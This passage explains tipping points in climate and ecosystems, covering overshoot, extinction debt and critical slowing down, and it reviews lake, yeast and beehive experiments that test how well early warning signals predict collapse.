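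How long warming stays above a tipping threshold can matter more than how far it rises above it. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues simulated the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, with an assumed threshold of 4 °C of warming. In one run, warming peaked 1 °C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The flow fell from 9 million cubic metres per second to 2 million and never recovered. In the other run, warming peaked 2 °C above the threshold but settled in 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened and then recovered.

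Systems that respond quickly can withstand much shorter overshoots of their thresholds than slow ones. The simulated ice cap and ocean circulation could withstand overshoots lasting centuries, while the monsoon and the Amazon forest had decades or only a few years. The same policy can therefore protect one system but not another. When warming peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle, the ice cap melted, but the forest, which has a higher threshold, was unharmed. When warming peaked at 5 °C and settled within 120 years, the ice cap survived, but the forest died back.

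Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues conclude that for slow systems the point of no return lies beyond the threshold. How far beyond depends on the system's timescale, how fast people can reduce warming, and the level at which warming settles. They acknowledge that available technology may not be able to cool the planet fast enough in the most extreme cases.

The rule also overestimates the permitted time for large overshoots. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, showed that it holds only while the excess is small compared with the margin, and that the permitted time shrinks faster beyond that. For a driver that jumps past the threshold by five times the margin and later jumps back, the permitted time is about a quarter of what the rule gives. Random disturbances reduce the permitted time further, since they can tip a system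 whose driver never crosses the threshold. The climate simulations also treat each system separately, although the collapse of one could bring another closer to its threshold.

Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) reported two reactions to the climate results. Peter Cox, one of the researchers, said they gave people a reason to keep trying even after crossing a threshold. Another scientist, Lade, feared that readers would conclude they could wait a century before acting. The equations support Cox only if people can bring the driver back down, because merely stopping its rise would leave it above the threshold.

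Such an actor may even reach its point of no return before the tipping point. Suppose r falls by 0.01 a year, and the actor can halt the fall but never reverse it. Halting it takes ten years, during which r keeps falling at the same rate. To stop r before the tipping point at −0.385, the actor must start before r reaches −0.285. r reaches that level ten years before the tipping point, when the state is still above 0.8 and appears stable.

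### Losing the way back without a tipping point

Some systems reach a point of no return without any stable state disappearing. An aeroplane, for example, reaches its point of no return because its fuel runs down.

Skills can run out in the same way. A hypothetical national health service has 400 radiologists who can read X-rays without AI. Twenty of them retire each year, and no one learns to replace them. If the service needs at least 100 of them as teachers to train a new generation in an acceptable time, it passes the point of no return after 15 years. Twenty people retire that year, as in the years before and after, and the hospitals run as usual. But the service can no longer go back, even though the loss doesn't feed on itself and there is no hysteresis.

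This kind of point of no return is easier to miss than a collapse because the state doesn't change suddenly. It is also easier to predict in one respect, because the health service needs only a count of its radiologists and a defensible estimate of how many teachers it would need, not a theory of stability.

### Collapse that is already under way

A system can be heading for collapse while it still looks healthy, because it may move only slowly away from a state that is no longer stable. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that both have a threshold of 2 °C, in a steadily warming climate that crosses it after 50 years. The fast system tips almost immediately. The slow one stays close to its original state for decades and does not finish tipping until about year 100, so an observer in year 60 might well conclude that the threshold had been a false alarm.

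Ecologists call this interval borrowed time. A slow shift is easy to overlook or deny, and people have little reason to accept costly measures to protect a reef or a forest that seems to be doing well. But those measures can still work. Hastings and colleagues point out that fairly quick action could rescue a coral reef that has in effect already tipped. They also describe systems that drift for a long time through what looks like a stable regime and then shift abruptly, even though their driver last changed long before or never changed at all.

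The best-known example of delayed collapse is extinction debt, the future loss of species that past destruction of habitat has already made inevitable unless someone restores the habitat. The term comes from Tilman, May and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*. Their model divides a landscape into many small sites. Strong competitors take sites from weaker ones, while weaker species survive by spreading faster. For the strongest competitor, the equation is

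dp/dt = c × p × (1 − D − p) − m × p,

where p is the share of all sites it occupies, c its rate of colonisation, m its death rate and D the share of sites that people have destroyed. The species settles at p = 1 − D − m/c. Once D exceeds 1 − m/c, the only resting place is zero. But 1 − m/c is also the share of sites that the species occupied before any destruction, so a dominant species that filled 20% of an intact landscape is doomed once people destroy more than 20% of the sites, provided that the destroyed sites are scattered at random.

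A doomed species can take a very long time to die out. Suppose c is 0.1 a year and m is 0.08, which gives that 20% share, and people destroy a random quarter of the sites at once. The species immediately drops to 15% of the original sites, then to 7% after 50 years, 4% after a century and 2% after two centuries. Had people destroyed only 15% of the sites, the species would have survived, but it would still have fallen from 17% of the sites to 11% after 50 years before levelling off at 5%. Both the doomed population and the safe one shrink for decades, and a headcount alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

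Tilman and colleagues found that the best competitors die out first because they are the poorest at spreading to new sites. These are often the most common species, which conservationists had tended to regard as safe. In their model, each further loss of habitat also causes more extinctions when the habitat is already more fragmented. Tilman said in Down To Earth's *Doomed to extinction* (1994) that some apparently thriving species might disappear within about 100 years even if all their remaining habitat were preserved.

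The size of the extinction debt depends heavily on the pattern of destruction. Loehle objected in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited* that the model assumes destroyed sites are scattered at random, so that every surviving plant loses some of its seeds to them. If people clear a solid block of 30 by 30 sites from a grid of 100 by 100, they destroy 9% of the habitat, but only plants along the edge of the block lose seeds. Loehle calculated that this reduces reproduction in the remaining habitat by 0.66%. The model therefore overstates the debt where large areas survive intact, though it understates the debt where the damage is repeated random killing, as with slash-and-burn farming.

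Field studies support the idea of extinction debt, though some of the estimates are doubtful. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* compared 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of specialised long-lived plant species in a remnant matched the past landscape better than the present one, as expected if many of them had yet to die out. Short-lived butterflies showed no such debt over about 40 years. Other researchers inferred debts from the gap between the number of extinctions they predicted from lost habitat area and the smaller number they observed. *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011) argues that this method of prediction is biased upwards. If so, part of that gap isn't debt, but the grassland result still stands because it doesn't depend on the method.

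Extinctions take longer to occur when populations are larger. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, combined data from many places and measured how long it takes for half of an extinction debt to turn into extinctions. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, this time grew roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species. Four times as many individuals would thus mean about twice the delay, which gives people more time to intervene but also means the problem can go unnoticed for longer. *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* suggests, more speculatively, that on continents where populations are now shrinking, the first extinctions may be too few to detect even though massive losses will follow.

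An extinction debt becomes irreversible some time after it arises. In the basic equation, restoring the habitat saves the species as long as any individuals survive, so the point of no return is extinction. *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* (2018) adds the realistic assumption that small populations are worse at colonising new sites. Below a certain size, the species then dies out even in habitat that would have supported a larger population. Restoration therefore has to come before the population falls below that size, which may be long before the last individual dies.

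### What there is to measure beforehand

A slow approach to a bifurcation gives the most advance evidence of tipping. As the system loses stability, it takes longer to recover from each disturbance. Most statistical warning methods are designed to detect signs of this slower recovery, according to a review by Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*.

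Noise-induced tipping is mostly unpredictable. For example, even the most detailed climate record could not warn of an asteroid impact. The exception, which Dakos and colleagues consider common in practice, is when noise tips a system that is also drifting towards a bifurcation. Measurements can then show that the risk of tipping is growing, but not which disturbance will cause it.

Dakos and colleagues think that rate-induced tipping could give some warning, whereas Fang and colleagues argue that the usual methods fail because a rapidly changing system is far from equilibrium. The sliding landscape suggests that both can be right. If the landscape speeds up gradually, the ball falls further and further behind the valley floor and recovers more slowly, as it would near a bifurcation. If the landscape moves faster than the critical speed from the start, there is no such build-up to observe.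 Observers can still measure the speed of the driver, but that helps only if they already know the critical rate.

A dwindling stock needs to be measured directly. Fluctuations in the hospitals' performance would not show how many capable radiologists were left, since the AI would be doing the work either way. With an extinction debt, the present number of species is a poor guide to future losses. Old maps of the habitat are better evidence, as is whether the surviving species are still replacing themselves. When a driver has already passed a bifurcation, signs of weakening stability come too late to warn of the crossing. People then need to know where the threshold was, how long ago the driver crossed it, and how quickly they can bring it back.

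## Critical slowing down as a warning signal

In critical slowing down, a system recovers more and more slowly from disturbances as it nears a fold bifurcation. This begins while the system still looks healthy, and people can look for it without knowing what is driving the change or where the tipping point lies.

### Why recovery slows

Near its tipping point, the equation for the ball and the valley reduces to a simpler one:

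dx/dt = μ − x²

As before, x is the state, and μ is the driver's remaining distance from the tipping point. While μ is positive, the system has a stable state at x = √μ and an unstable one at x = −√μ. The two meet at the tipping point, where μ = 0.

Suppose a small disturbance moves the system from √μ to √μ + y. Putting this into the equation gives

dy/dt = −2√μ × y − y².

If y is small, y² is negligible, so the displacement shrinks at the return rate k = 2√μ. After a time t, a share e^(−kt) of the displacement remains. As μ falls towards zero, so does k.

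In this equation, k also equals the distance between the stable and unstable states. An observer can therefore use how fast the system recovers from small disturbances to learn how large a disturbance it would survive. In other systems the recovery rate and this distance need not be equal, but both shrink as the system approaches a fold.

Few records contain one clean disturbance followed by one clean recovery. Small shocks arrive all the time, and slow recovery changes the statistics of the fluctuations they cause:

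| Distance to tipping, μ | Return rate, k | Time to undo half a displacement | Autocorrelation one time unit apart | Variance (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 10 |

The autocorrelation rises because more of each displacement remains from one measurement to the next. If the system recovers at rate k, a share e^(−k) of a displacement remains after one time unit. New shocks during that time are independent of earlier ones, so the correlation between measurements one time unit apart is e^(−k).

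The variance rises because the effects of the shocks accumulate. Suppose the shocks add variance at a constant rate s². Recovery removes it at 2k times the current variance, since the square of a displacement shrinks twice as fast as the displacement. These rates balance when the variance is s²/(2k), which is 0.25, 0.5 and 2.5 times s² for the three rows of the table.

Stronger shocks also raise the variance. Stormier weather that doubled s² would double the variance of a stable lake, just as if μ had fallen from 1 to 0.25. The stormier weather would not change the autocorrelation, which is why researchers often report both measures, as Dakos and colleagues explain in their review of tipping-point warnings. Autocorrelation can also mislead, because it rises if the weather becomes more persistent, with longer hot and cold spells.

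Most of the rise in autocorrelation comes late. If μ falls from 1 by 0.01 a year and time is measured in weeks, the week-to-week autocorrelation rises only from 0.14 to 0.37 in the first 75 years, even though three-quarters of the margin is gone by then. It reaches 0.82 after another 24 years, and the stable state disappears a year later. A noisy system may leave the stable state sooner, because between μ = 1 and μ = 0.01 the typical size of the fluctuations roughly triples while the distance to the unstable state shrinks to a tenth of its initial value.

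### From a record to an alarm

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, explained how to look for slowing down in a series of measurements. They applied these methods to simulated data from a model in which grazing slowly increases until the grazed resource collapses, so that they knew exactly where the tipping point was.

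The analyst first fits a smooth curve to the record and subtracts it to remove the trend. If the algae in a lake increase all summer, each day's value will be close to the previous day's, and the autocorrelation will be high whether or not the lake is losing stability. However, a curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that the analyst is looking for.

Next, the analyst computes the indicators in a moving window. For daily data, the windows might be days 1 to 28, then days 2 to 29, and so on. In each window, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures the size of the fluctuations. To get the autocorrelation, the analyst can fit a straight line that predicts each value from the one before. A slope of 0.8 means the system closes about a fifth of the gap to its resting state at each step.

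The window length is a compromise. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried windows of 14 to 42 days on daily lake data and settled on 28. Longer windows blurred events together, and those shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results. Even with 28 measurements, an estimate of a true autocorrelation of 0.37 is typically off by about 0.18, so the rise from 0.14 to 0.37 in the table would be hard to tell from chance. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 350 measurements.

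The spacing of the measurements also matters. In the last row of the table, the autocorrelation is 0.82 between measurements one time unit apart but only 0.14 between measurements ten units apart. A system far from tipping has that same low autocorrelation at a spacing of one unit. Many monitoring programmes lose the signal because they deliberately space their samples widely enough to make successive values independent.

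Kendall's τ then measures how consistently an indicator rises. Suppose five successive windows give autocorrelations of 0.20, 0.25, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.40. The later value is higher in nine of the ten possible pairs. Kendall's τ is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, or (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A steady rise would give 1, and no trend would give about 0. But neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so their indicators drift up and down together, and a stable system can produce a high τ by chance. To check for this, analysts simulate many records of a system whose stability never changes and count how often τ is at least as high as the observed value.

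Kendall's τ suits a finished record, but to raise an alarm in time, someone has to decide beforehand how high an indicator may go. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) reports a lake experiment in which the alarm level was two standard deviations above the value in an undisturbed lake nearby. A lower level would give more false alarms, and a higher one would give later warnings. The choice depends on how bad a false alarm and a missed collapse would each be, which can't be worked out from the mathematics of slowing down.

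### Disturbing the system on purpose

The alternative is to disturb the system and time its recovery. If a population takes seven days to regain half of what it lost, its return rate is about 0.1 a day. This calculation needs no windows or trend lines. But the method requires a distinct disturbance and a known resting state, and outside a laboratory people often have neither. Disturbing a system that may be close to its limit is also risky. In a large forest, it is safer to clear a small patch and measure how fast it grows back.

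In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues used both methods on cyanobacteria, photosynthetic bacteria also called blue-green algae. Very bright light damages these cells, and a dense culture survives it because the cells shade one another. Above a critical light level, the shade is no longer enough and the population collapses. Over a wide range of light levels, the culture recovered more slowly from small disturbances the closer it was to the critical level. The autocorrelation of its natural fluctuations also rose. A follow-up experiment, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, confirmed that cyanobacteria under light stress have two stable states, with hysteresis between them.

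### Water fleas and yeast

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, kept some laboratory populations of water fleas on constant food and slowly cut the food of others until they died out. Four indicators showed signs of the coming transition as early as 110 days beforehand, or about eight generations. Drake and Griffen needed the populations on constant food for comparison, because without them they had trouble distinguishing the warning from the fluctuations of populations that were still settling down before the food began to run short.

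Two years later, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) argued in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that neither experiment had shown warning signals before a fold at a known position, because nobody had directly measured where the tipping points lay. The water fleas had probably gone through a smoother kind of bifurcation rather than a fold, with the stable population size declining gradually to zero. If so, slowing down isn't specific to abrupt collapse.

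Dai and colleagues mapped a fold in full, using baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have digested. A sparse population therefore grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh sugar solution and discarded the rest. A dilution factor of 750 means they kept one part in 750, so a higher factor works like a higher death rate.

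They started cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors and watched which survived. At a factor of 250, every population settled at a healthy density. Between 500 and 1,600, populations that started above a critical density survived and those that started below it died out. As the dilution factor increased, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until they met. Beyond that point, every culture collapsed.

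The researchers looked for warnings by keeping at least 46 cultures at each of several dilution factors and tracking them for five days. The fluctuations began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, and their size relative to the average density eventually more than quadrupled. The autocorrelation time, over which a fluctuation fades to about a third of its size, rose from less than two days to more than a week. This is equivalent to the day-to-day autocorrelation rising from below 0.61 to above 0.87, and most of the rise came beyond a dilution factor of 1,200. A third proposed indicator, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, didn't change systematically.

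Dai and colleagues also tested resilience directly by adding salt to some of the cultures for a day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, and those at higher ones died out. The highest factor in this test was 825, roughly half the value at the tipping point and below the level at which the fluctuations had begun to grow noticeably. A strong enough shock could therefore destroy a population before the usual indicators gave any clear warning.

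The yeast experiment is the cleanest confirmation of the theory, but its design is hard to copy elsewhere. Dai and colleagues compared dozens of identical populations, each under constant conditions, whereas a fishery manager has one fishery in changing conditions. They acknowledge that long enough records are often hard to get in the field.

### A whole lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues moved the test outdoors to Peter Lake, a 2.7-hectare lake in Michigan. In 2008 it contained many small fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which prey on them. Small fish eat zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that eat algae, so adding bass would disturb the whole food web. Paul Lake, on the other side of an earthen dike, was already full of bass and served as the reference.

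The researchers added 12 adult bass in July 2008 and another 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass produced nearly 1,300 young in 2009. By about mid-August 2010, Peter Lake had as few small fish as Paul Lake.

Every day Carpenter and colleagues measured chlorophyll, the green pigment that shows how much algae the water contains. In July 2009 the return rate in Peter Lake fell close to zero, and for much of that year the variance was far higher than in Paul Lake. They concluded that the warning had come more than a year before the change was complete.

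That lead time is measured to the end of the transition, and the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether anyone could still have reversed the change at that stage, so the warning may have come before or after the point of no return.

Conditions were also close to ideal. The bass population grew slowly compared with the life cycle of the plankton, the researchers took measurements constantly, and Paul Lake had the same weather. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) adds that ecologists already understood such lakes well enough to expect the bass to cause a sudden transition. The experiment is good evidence that warnings can precede a transition that researchers have planned, but it can't show how often the same signals would appear in an unfamiliar lake without a transition following.

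In a later experiment, Carpenter, Batt and colleagues fertilised Peter Lake and the darker Tuesday Lake at the same rate, while sensors took readings every five minutes. A bloom of cyanobacteria began in Peter Lake after 70 days, but none occurred in Tuesday Lake. In Peter Lake, both the standard deviation and the autocorrelation of the pigment readings had crossed the alarm level more than 55 days before the bloom began.

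Carpenter and colleagues counted this as two correct forecasts out of two. But the autocorrelation in Tuesday Lake had also risen significantly, about two weeks after they began adding nutrients. Autocorrelation alone would have given a false alarm, and they could count the forecast as correct only because they read the two indicators together and the standard deviation didn't rise until day 80.

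Autocorrelation also performed poorly in further tests on lakes. Alarms based on standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when nutrients were pushing a lake towards a bloom as when they weren't. For autocorrelation, the rate of true alarms was no higher than the rate of false alarms for any measured variable. This is a difficulty for the theory, because a change in the weather can raise the variance by itself, and autocorrelation was supposed to guard against mistaking such a rise for a warning.

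### An alarm that reversed a bloom

In June 2015 the researchers returned to Peter Lake to test whether acting on an alarm would work. Michael Pace led the experiment, which was published as *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017). The team added nutrients to Peter Lake and compared it with two other lakes, one that received no added nutrients and one that received them throughout. They set the alarm levels in advance and agreed to stop adding nutrients to Peter Lake when the indicators exceeded those levels.

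According to *Long-term studies and reproducibility* (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019), the team added 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre to Peter Lake each day, ten times its natural supply, along with nitrogen. They stopped in response to the alarm after 28 days, on 30 June. By then they had added about 2.3 kilograms of phosphorus in total, a third of what the lake had received over the previous summer.

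The algal pigments in Peter Lake soon declined, as did the oxygen saturation and pH, which algae raise as they photosynthesise. All three came to resemble the values in the lake without added nutrients, while the lake still receiving nutrients developed a large bloom. In *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017), Pace said the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

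The comparison lakes helped the team interpret this result. If a cool spell had caused the algae in Peter Lake to decline, the algae in the enriched lake should have declined too. The team used the unenriched lake as a baseline for the alarm and later as a standard for judging the recovery. Pace (2017) said in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* that reference lakes, models and prior knowledge of the lakes had greatly helped. The team could respond within the season because the alarm was automatic and used continuous sensor data. Monthly laboratory tests would have given them one or two readings by 30 June.

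The team also knew what was causing the change, because they were adding the nutrients themselves, and they could stop. Most lakes get their phosphorus from many farms and towns. An alarm there doesn't identify the source, and reducing the flow could take years of negotiation and building. Pace limited his claim for the method to cases where people could quickly cut the nutrients or treat the algae. Contamin and Ellison (2009) had already complained that researchers were proposing indicators without working out whether the indicators left enough time to act, since a system may have too much inertia to stop.

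Even someone who controls the driver, in this case phosphorus, can learn from monitoring the lake, because the dose alone was a poor guide to Peter Lake's response in some years. In nine summers of fertilisation, the algae grew roughly as expected in seven and much less than expected in 2013 and 2014, when the water was unusually dark. No bloom appeared at all in 2013. Even so, the researchers thought it safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes than to rely on warnings.

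The experiment had a more basic limitation as a test of detecting a point of no return, because a bloom in one summer did not commit the lake to another. Pace and colleagues found that the nutrients didn't carry over. Spring phosphorus in Peter Lake averaged 13.7 milligrams per cubic metre after a summer of fertilisation and 13.3 after a summer without it. The team showed that people can act on an alarm in time to reverse a bloom, but not that the alarm would come in time in a lake where an established bloom would persist after the nutrients stopped.

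### A sign of falling stability, without a date

Slowing down indicates that a system is becoming less stable. It can precede a smooth decline as well as a collapse, so it can't be used alone to predict what kind of change will follow. Boettiger and colleagues also describe sudden shifts that occur without it. In one model, a population of prey fluctuates chaotically under growing attack from predators, and its variance falls as extinction approaches.

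Slowing down also does not show how much time is left. In the simple equation, an observer could in principle calculate it, because the square of the return rate k is 4μ and so falls in a straight line if μ does. In the earlier example, k² falls from 4 to 1 over the first 75 years, and extending the line correctly gives zero after 100 years. But if the observer estimates k after 75 years as 1.2 instead of 1, the calculation puts the tipping point 42 years ahead, and an estimate of 0.8 puts it 14 years ahead, when the true figure is 25. Either error in k corresponds to an error of only 0.07 or 0.08 in the autocorrelation, less than half the typical error from a window of 28 measurements. The calculation also assumes that the system is approaching a fold, that the driver will keep moving at the same speed, and that no large shock will intervene.

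The lead times in the lake experiments varied just as widely. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, combined six cases in which researchers fertilised a lake for a season. Five ended in a bloom, and the warnings came 1 to 61 days beforehand. According to *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms* (2026), lake managers need days to weeks of notice, so some of these warnings would have been useful and others too late.

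Whether a warning comes before the point of no return also depends on how fast people can act. Two weeks' notice was enough at Peter Lake because the researchers could stop adding phosphorus the same day. The same notice would come almost five years too late for a town that needs five years to build a sewage works and whose lake would not recover from a bloom.

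## How well warning signals predict real transitions

The researchers at Peter Lake caused the change themselves, measured the lake constantly and had similar lakes nearby for comparison. Most people who want a warning have a single record of a system they understand much less well. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for relying on a signal in such cases: the system must be capable of a transition that critical slowing down precedes, the slowing down must be detectable in the available measurements, and the signal must distinguish systems that will collapse from those that won't, early enough for someone to act.

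### The right kind of transition

Lakes are the standard example of ecosystems with two stable states. To find out how often they really tip, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere, Loch Leven and Lake Washington. They treated the algae and the tiny animals in each lake's plankton as separate communities, 18 in all. A community counted as having passed through a fold only if its density jumped at some date, jumped at a matching point when plotted against the lake's temperature and nutrients, and clustered around two distinct levels. They also looked for hysteresis, meaning different densities under the same conditions.

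Only four of the 18 communities passed, each in a different lake: the algae in Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington, and the animals in Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona. Earlier researchers had reported an abrupt shift in Lake Mendota. Animal numbers there did jump, but the plot of those numbers against conditions showed no matching jump. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess. Hysteresis in a lake can go undetected if conditions never reverse far enough.

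They then tested the warning methods on 44 series of plankton data from before a fold and 242 series with no fold ahead. The table gives each method's chance of classifying a series correctly, with 95% ranges in brackets. An expanding window, unlike a moving one, keeps all the earlier data as it adds new measurements.

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, expanding window | 59% (38–77%) | 71% (47–87%) |
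| One series, expanding window | 57% (37–75%) | 67% (45–84%) |
| Several series combined, moving window | not clearly different from 50% | not clearly different from 50% |
| One series, moving window | not clearly different from 50% | 29% (14–51%) |
| EWSNet, a machine-learning model | about 41% | about 41% |

Every range in the table includes 50%, the success rate of a coin toss, even though O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the way of removing trends and seasons that gave each method the most correct predictions before known transitions.

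EWSNet's results look worse still when split into hits and false alarms. In yearly data, one version raised an alarm for 88% of the series that were heading for a fold and 94% of those that weren't. For another version, trained on rescaled data, the rates were 8% and 3%. Neither version was much use for telling the two groups apart.

The test is strict in that it counted a warning before an abrupt shift as a mistake if the shift wasn't a fold, even though the warning might still have been useful to a lake manager. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that ecologists should look for loss of stability in general and rely less on the theory of folds.

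Even a system approaching a fold may not behave as the simple theory predicts. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe a mechanism in which the ball's valley gets narrower instead of shallower. The ball then returns faster as the transition approaches, so variance and autocorrelation fall. When slowing down occurs, it doesn't show which state the system will move to. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, gives the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which in simulations has several alternative stable states, including some in which only the northern or only the southern part has melted. The same signal could therefore precede either partial or total loss of the ice sheet.

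Proverbio and colleagues checked what type of transition honeybee colonies undergo before looking for any warning signal. In all three models they analysed, the colony's stable size shrinks smoothly to zero as the death rate of foraging bees rises, as with the starved water fleas in Drake and Griffen's experiment. Slowing down still precedes this kind of collapse, so colonies meet the first requirement. But because the decline is smooth, beekeepers can also watch the colony's size, which is simpler.

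### Measuring the signal in time

Proverbio and colleagues say a single bee's health might go through a true fold, but every reliable way of measuring it kills the bee. They therefore looked for the warning signal in whole colonies, first in simulations and then in real hives.

The simulations held a colony at each of ten rates of forager death, rising towards the critical rate. Variance and autocorrelation were calculated at each rate to check whether they rose from one rate to the next. A year of data per rate showed only brief fluctuations, even with a measurement every 2.4 hours. A lasting signal emerged after about 1,600 days (more than four years) at each rate, or about 44 years of data in total, but a colony infested with mites can collapse within one or two years.

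Measuring more often couldn't make up for the short record, because readings taken close together are nearly identical when a system recovers slowly. Only a longer record adds much information.

The signal can also be hidden because people are measuring the wrong thing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyse a system with many variables, only one of which is losing stability. The available record mixes that critical variable with others that remain stable. If they fluctuate independently, their variances add up. Suppose the stable part starts with ten times the variance of the critical part. The simple equation for a fold then gives these values:

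| Distance to tipping, μ | Variance of the critical variable (first row = 1) | Variance of the mixed record (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.82 |

Suppose an observer raises the alarm when the variance is 50% above its starting value, and μ falls from 1 by 0.01 a year. Measuring the critical variable directly gives 44 years' notice, while the mixed record gives a little over two. An observer who mistakes the mixed record for a record of the critical variable will also overestimate the distance to tipping. At μ = 0.01, they would calculate from the variance that 30% of the original margin is left, when the true figure is 1%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore warn against assuming that a system is safe because there is no signal.

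Warning signals are also harder to interpret when the noise is red, meaning that the shocks themselves persist, as in a long cold spell. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that red noise raises the autocorrelation at every distance from the tipping point. It can also make the variance rise faster, but it makes the estimates less certain, so observers need longer records to be confident of the rise. In nine of the ten real hives that Proverbio and colleagues studied, the temperature fluctuations before autumn looked like red noise.

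A fast-moving driver can also delay the signal. When Lohmann simulated a fold with such a driver, the variance and autocorrelation did not rise sharply until long after the driver had crossed the tipping point. By then the warning could help only if someone could still reverse the driver in time.

### Telling collapse from survival

The real hives were in northern Italy, where sensors recorded the temperature inside each one every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Five colonies received treatment against the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor*, and five untreated colonies were 4 km away. All the treated colonies survived, but four of the untreated ones collapsed. Bees keep their nest near 35 °C in summer, so one might expect a weakening colony to lose control of its temperature.

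Variance and autocorrelation rose in several of the infested hives, but similar rises occurred in colonies that survived. Someone looking back only at those infested hives might have concluded that the warning had worked.

Proverbio and colleagues compared collapsing and surviving colonies using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of collapses caught against the share of survivors wrongly flagged at each alarm level. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing colony scores higher on the indicator than a randomly chosen survivor. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

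| Indicator | Daily average temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Mean temperature did better than either indicator from the theory of slowing down, but all of these figures are uncertain. With only ten hives, an indicator with no predictive value would typically score about 0.2 above or below 0.5 by chance, so even 0.66 is consistent with guessing. Infestation and collapse also nearly coincided in this experiment. An indicator that separated the groups might have been responding to mites or to some difference between the two sites.

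Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for mean temperature that best balanced hits against false alarms. With the 20-minute data, this threshold eventually triggered an alarm in all ten hives. The median alarm date was 20 September for the infested hives and 23 September for the healthy ones. With daily averages, the threshold missed two of the four colonies that collapsed and flagged every colony that survived.

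Studying only systems that collapsed is called the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom error of confusing the chance that an innocent person fits the evidence with the chance that a person who fits the evidence is innocent. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction that had relied on a mathematician's testimony that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the culprit's description. The defendant matched it, but in a city of millions, other people might match it too.

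*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how this fallacy arises with warning signals. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that recover above a critical size and die out below it. Conditions never changed, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations still died out by chance. They examined the records just before these collapses, as researchers studying past collapses would, and found rising variance and autocorrelation more often than in the simulations as a whole.

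Chance can produce the signal because a population that tends to return to its normal size can die out only through a quick run of losses. During that run, each value is close to the one before and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large fluctuation can raise them, whether or not a collapse follows. These signals don't count as successful forecasts, even though the populations did die out, because most populations in the same position at the time of the forecast would have recovered.

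Evidence from past climate shifts and other collapses is weaker when researchers selected those cases because they had happened. The experiments with yeast and lakes are more trustworthy in this respect, because the researchers chose what to measure before they knew the outcome.

A reliable signal can still produce mostly false alarms if collapse is rare. Suppose 5% of a country's lakes are approaching a tipping point, and an alarm goes off for 80% of them and for 20% of the safe lakes. Out of 1,000 lakes, 50 are in danger and 950 are safe. The alarm goes off for 40 of the lakes in danger and 190 of the safe ones, so only 40 of the 230 alarms, or 17%, are correct.

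In the notation of probability, with S for the signal and C for an approaching collapse, this is Bayes' theorem:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / P(S) = 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.23 = 0.17.

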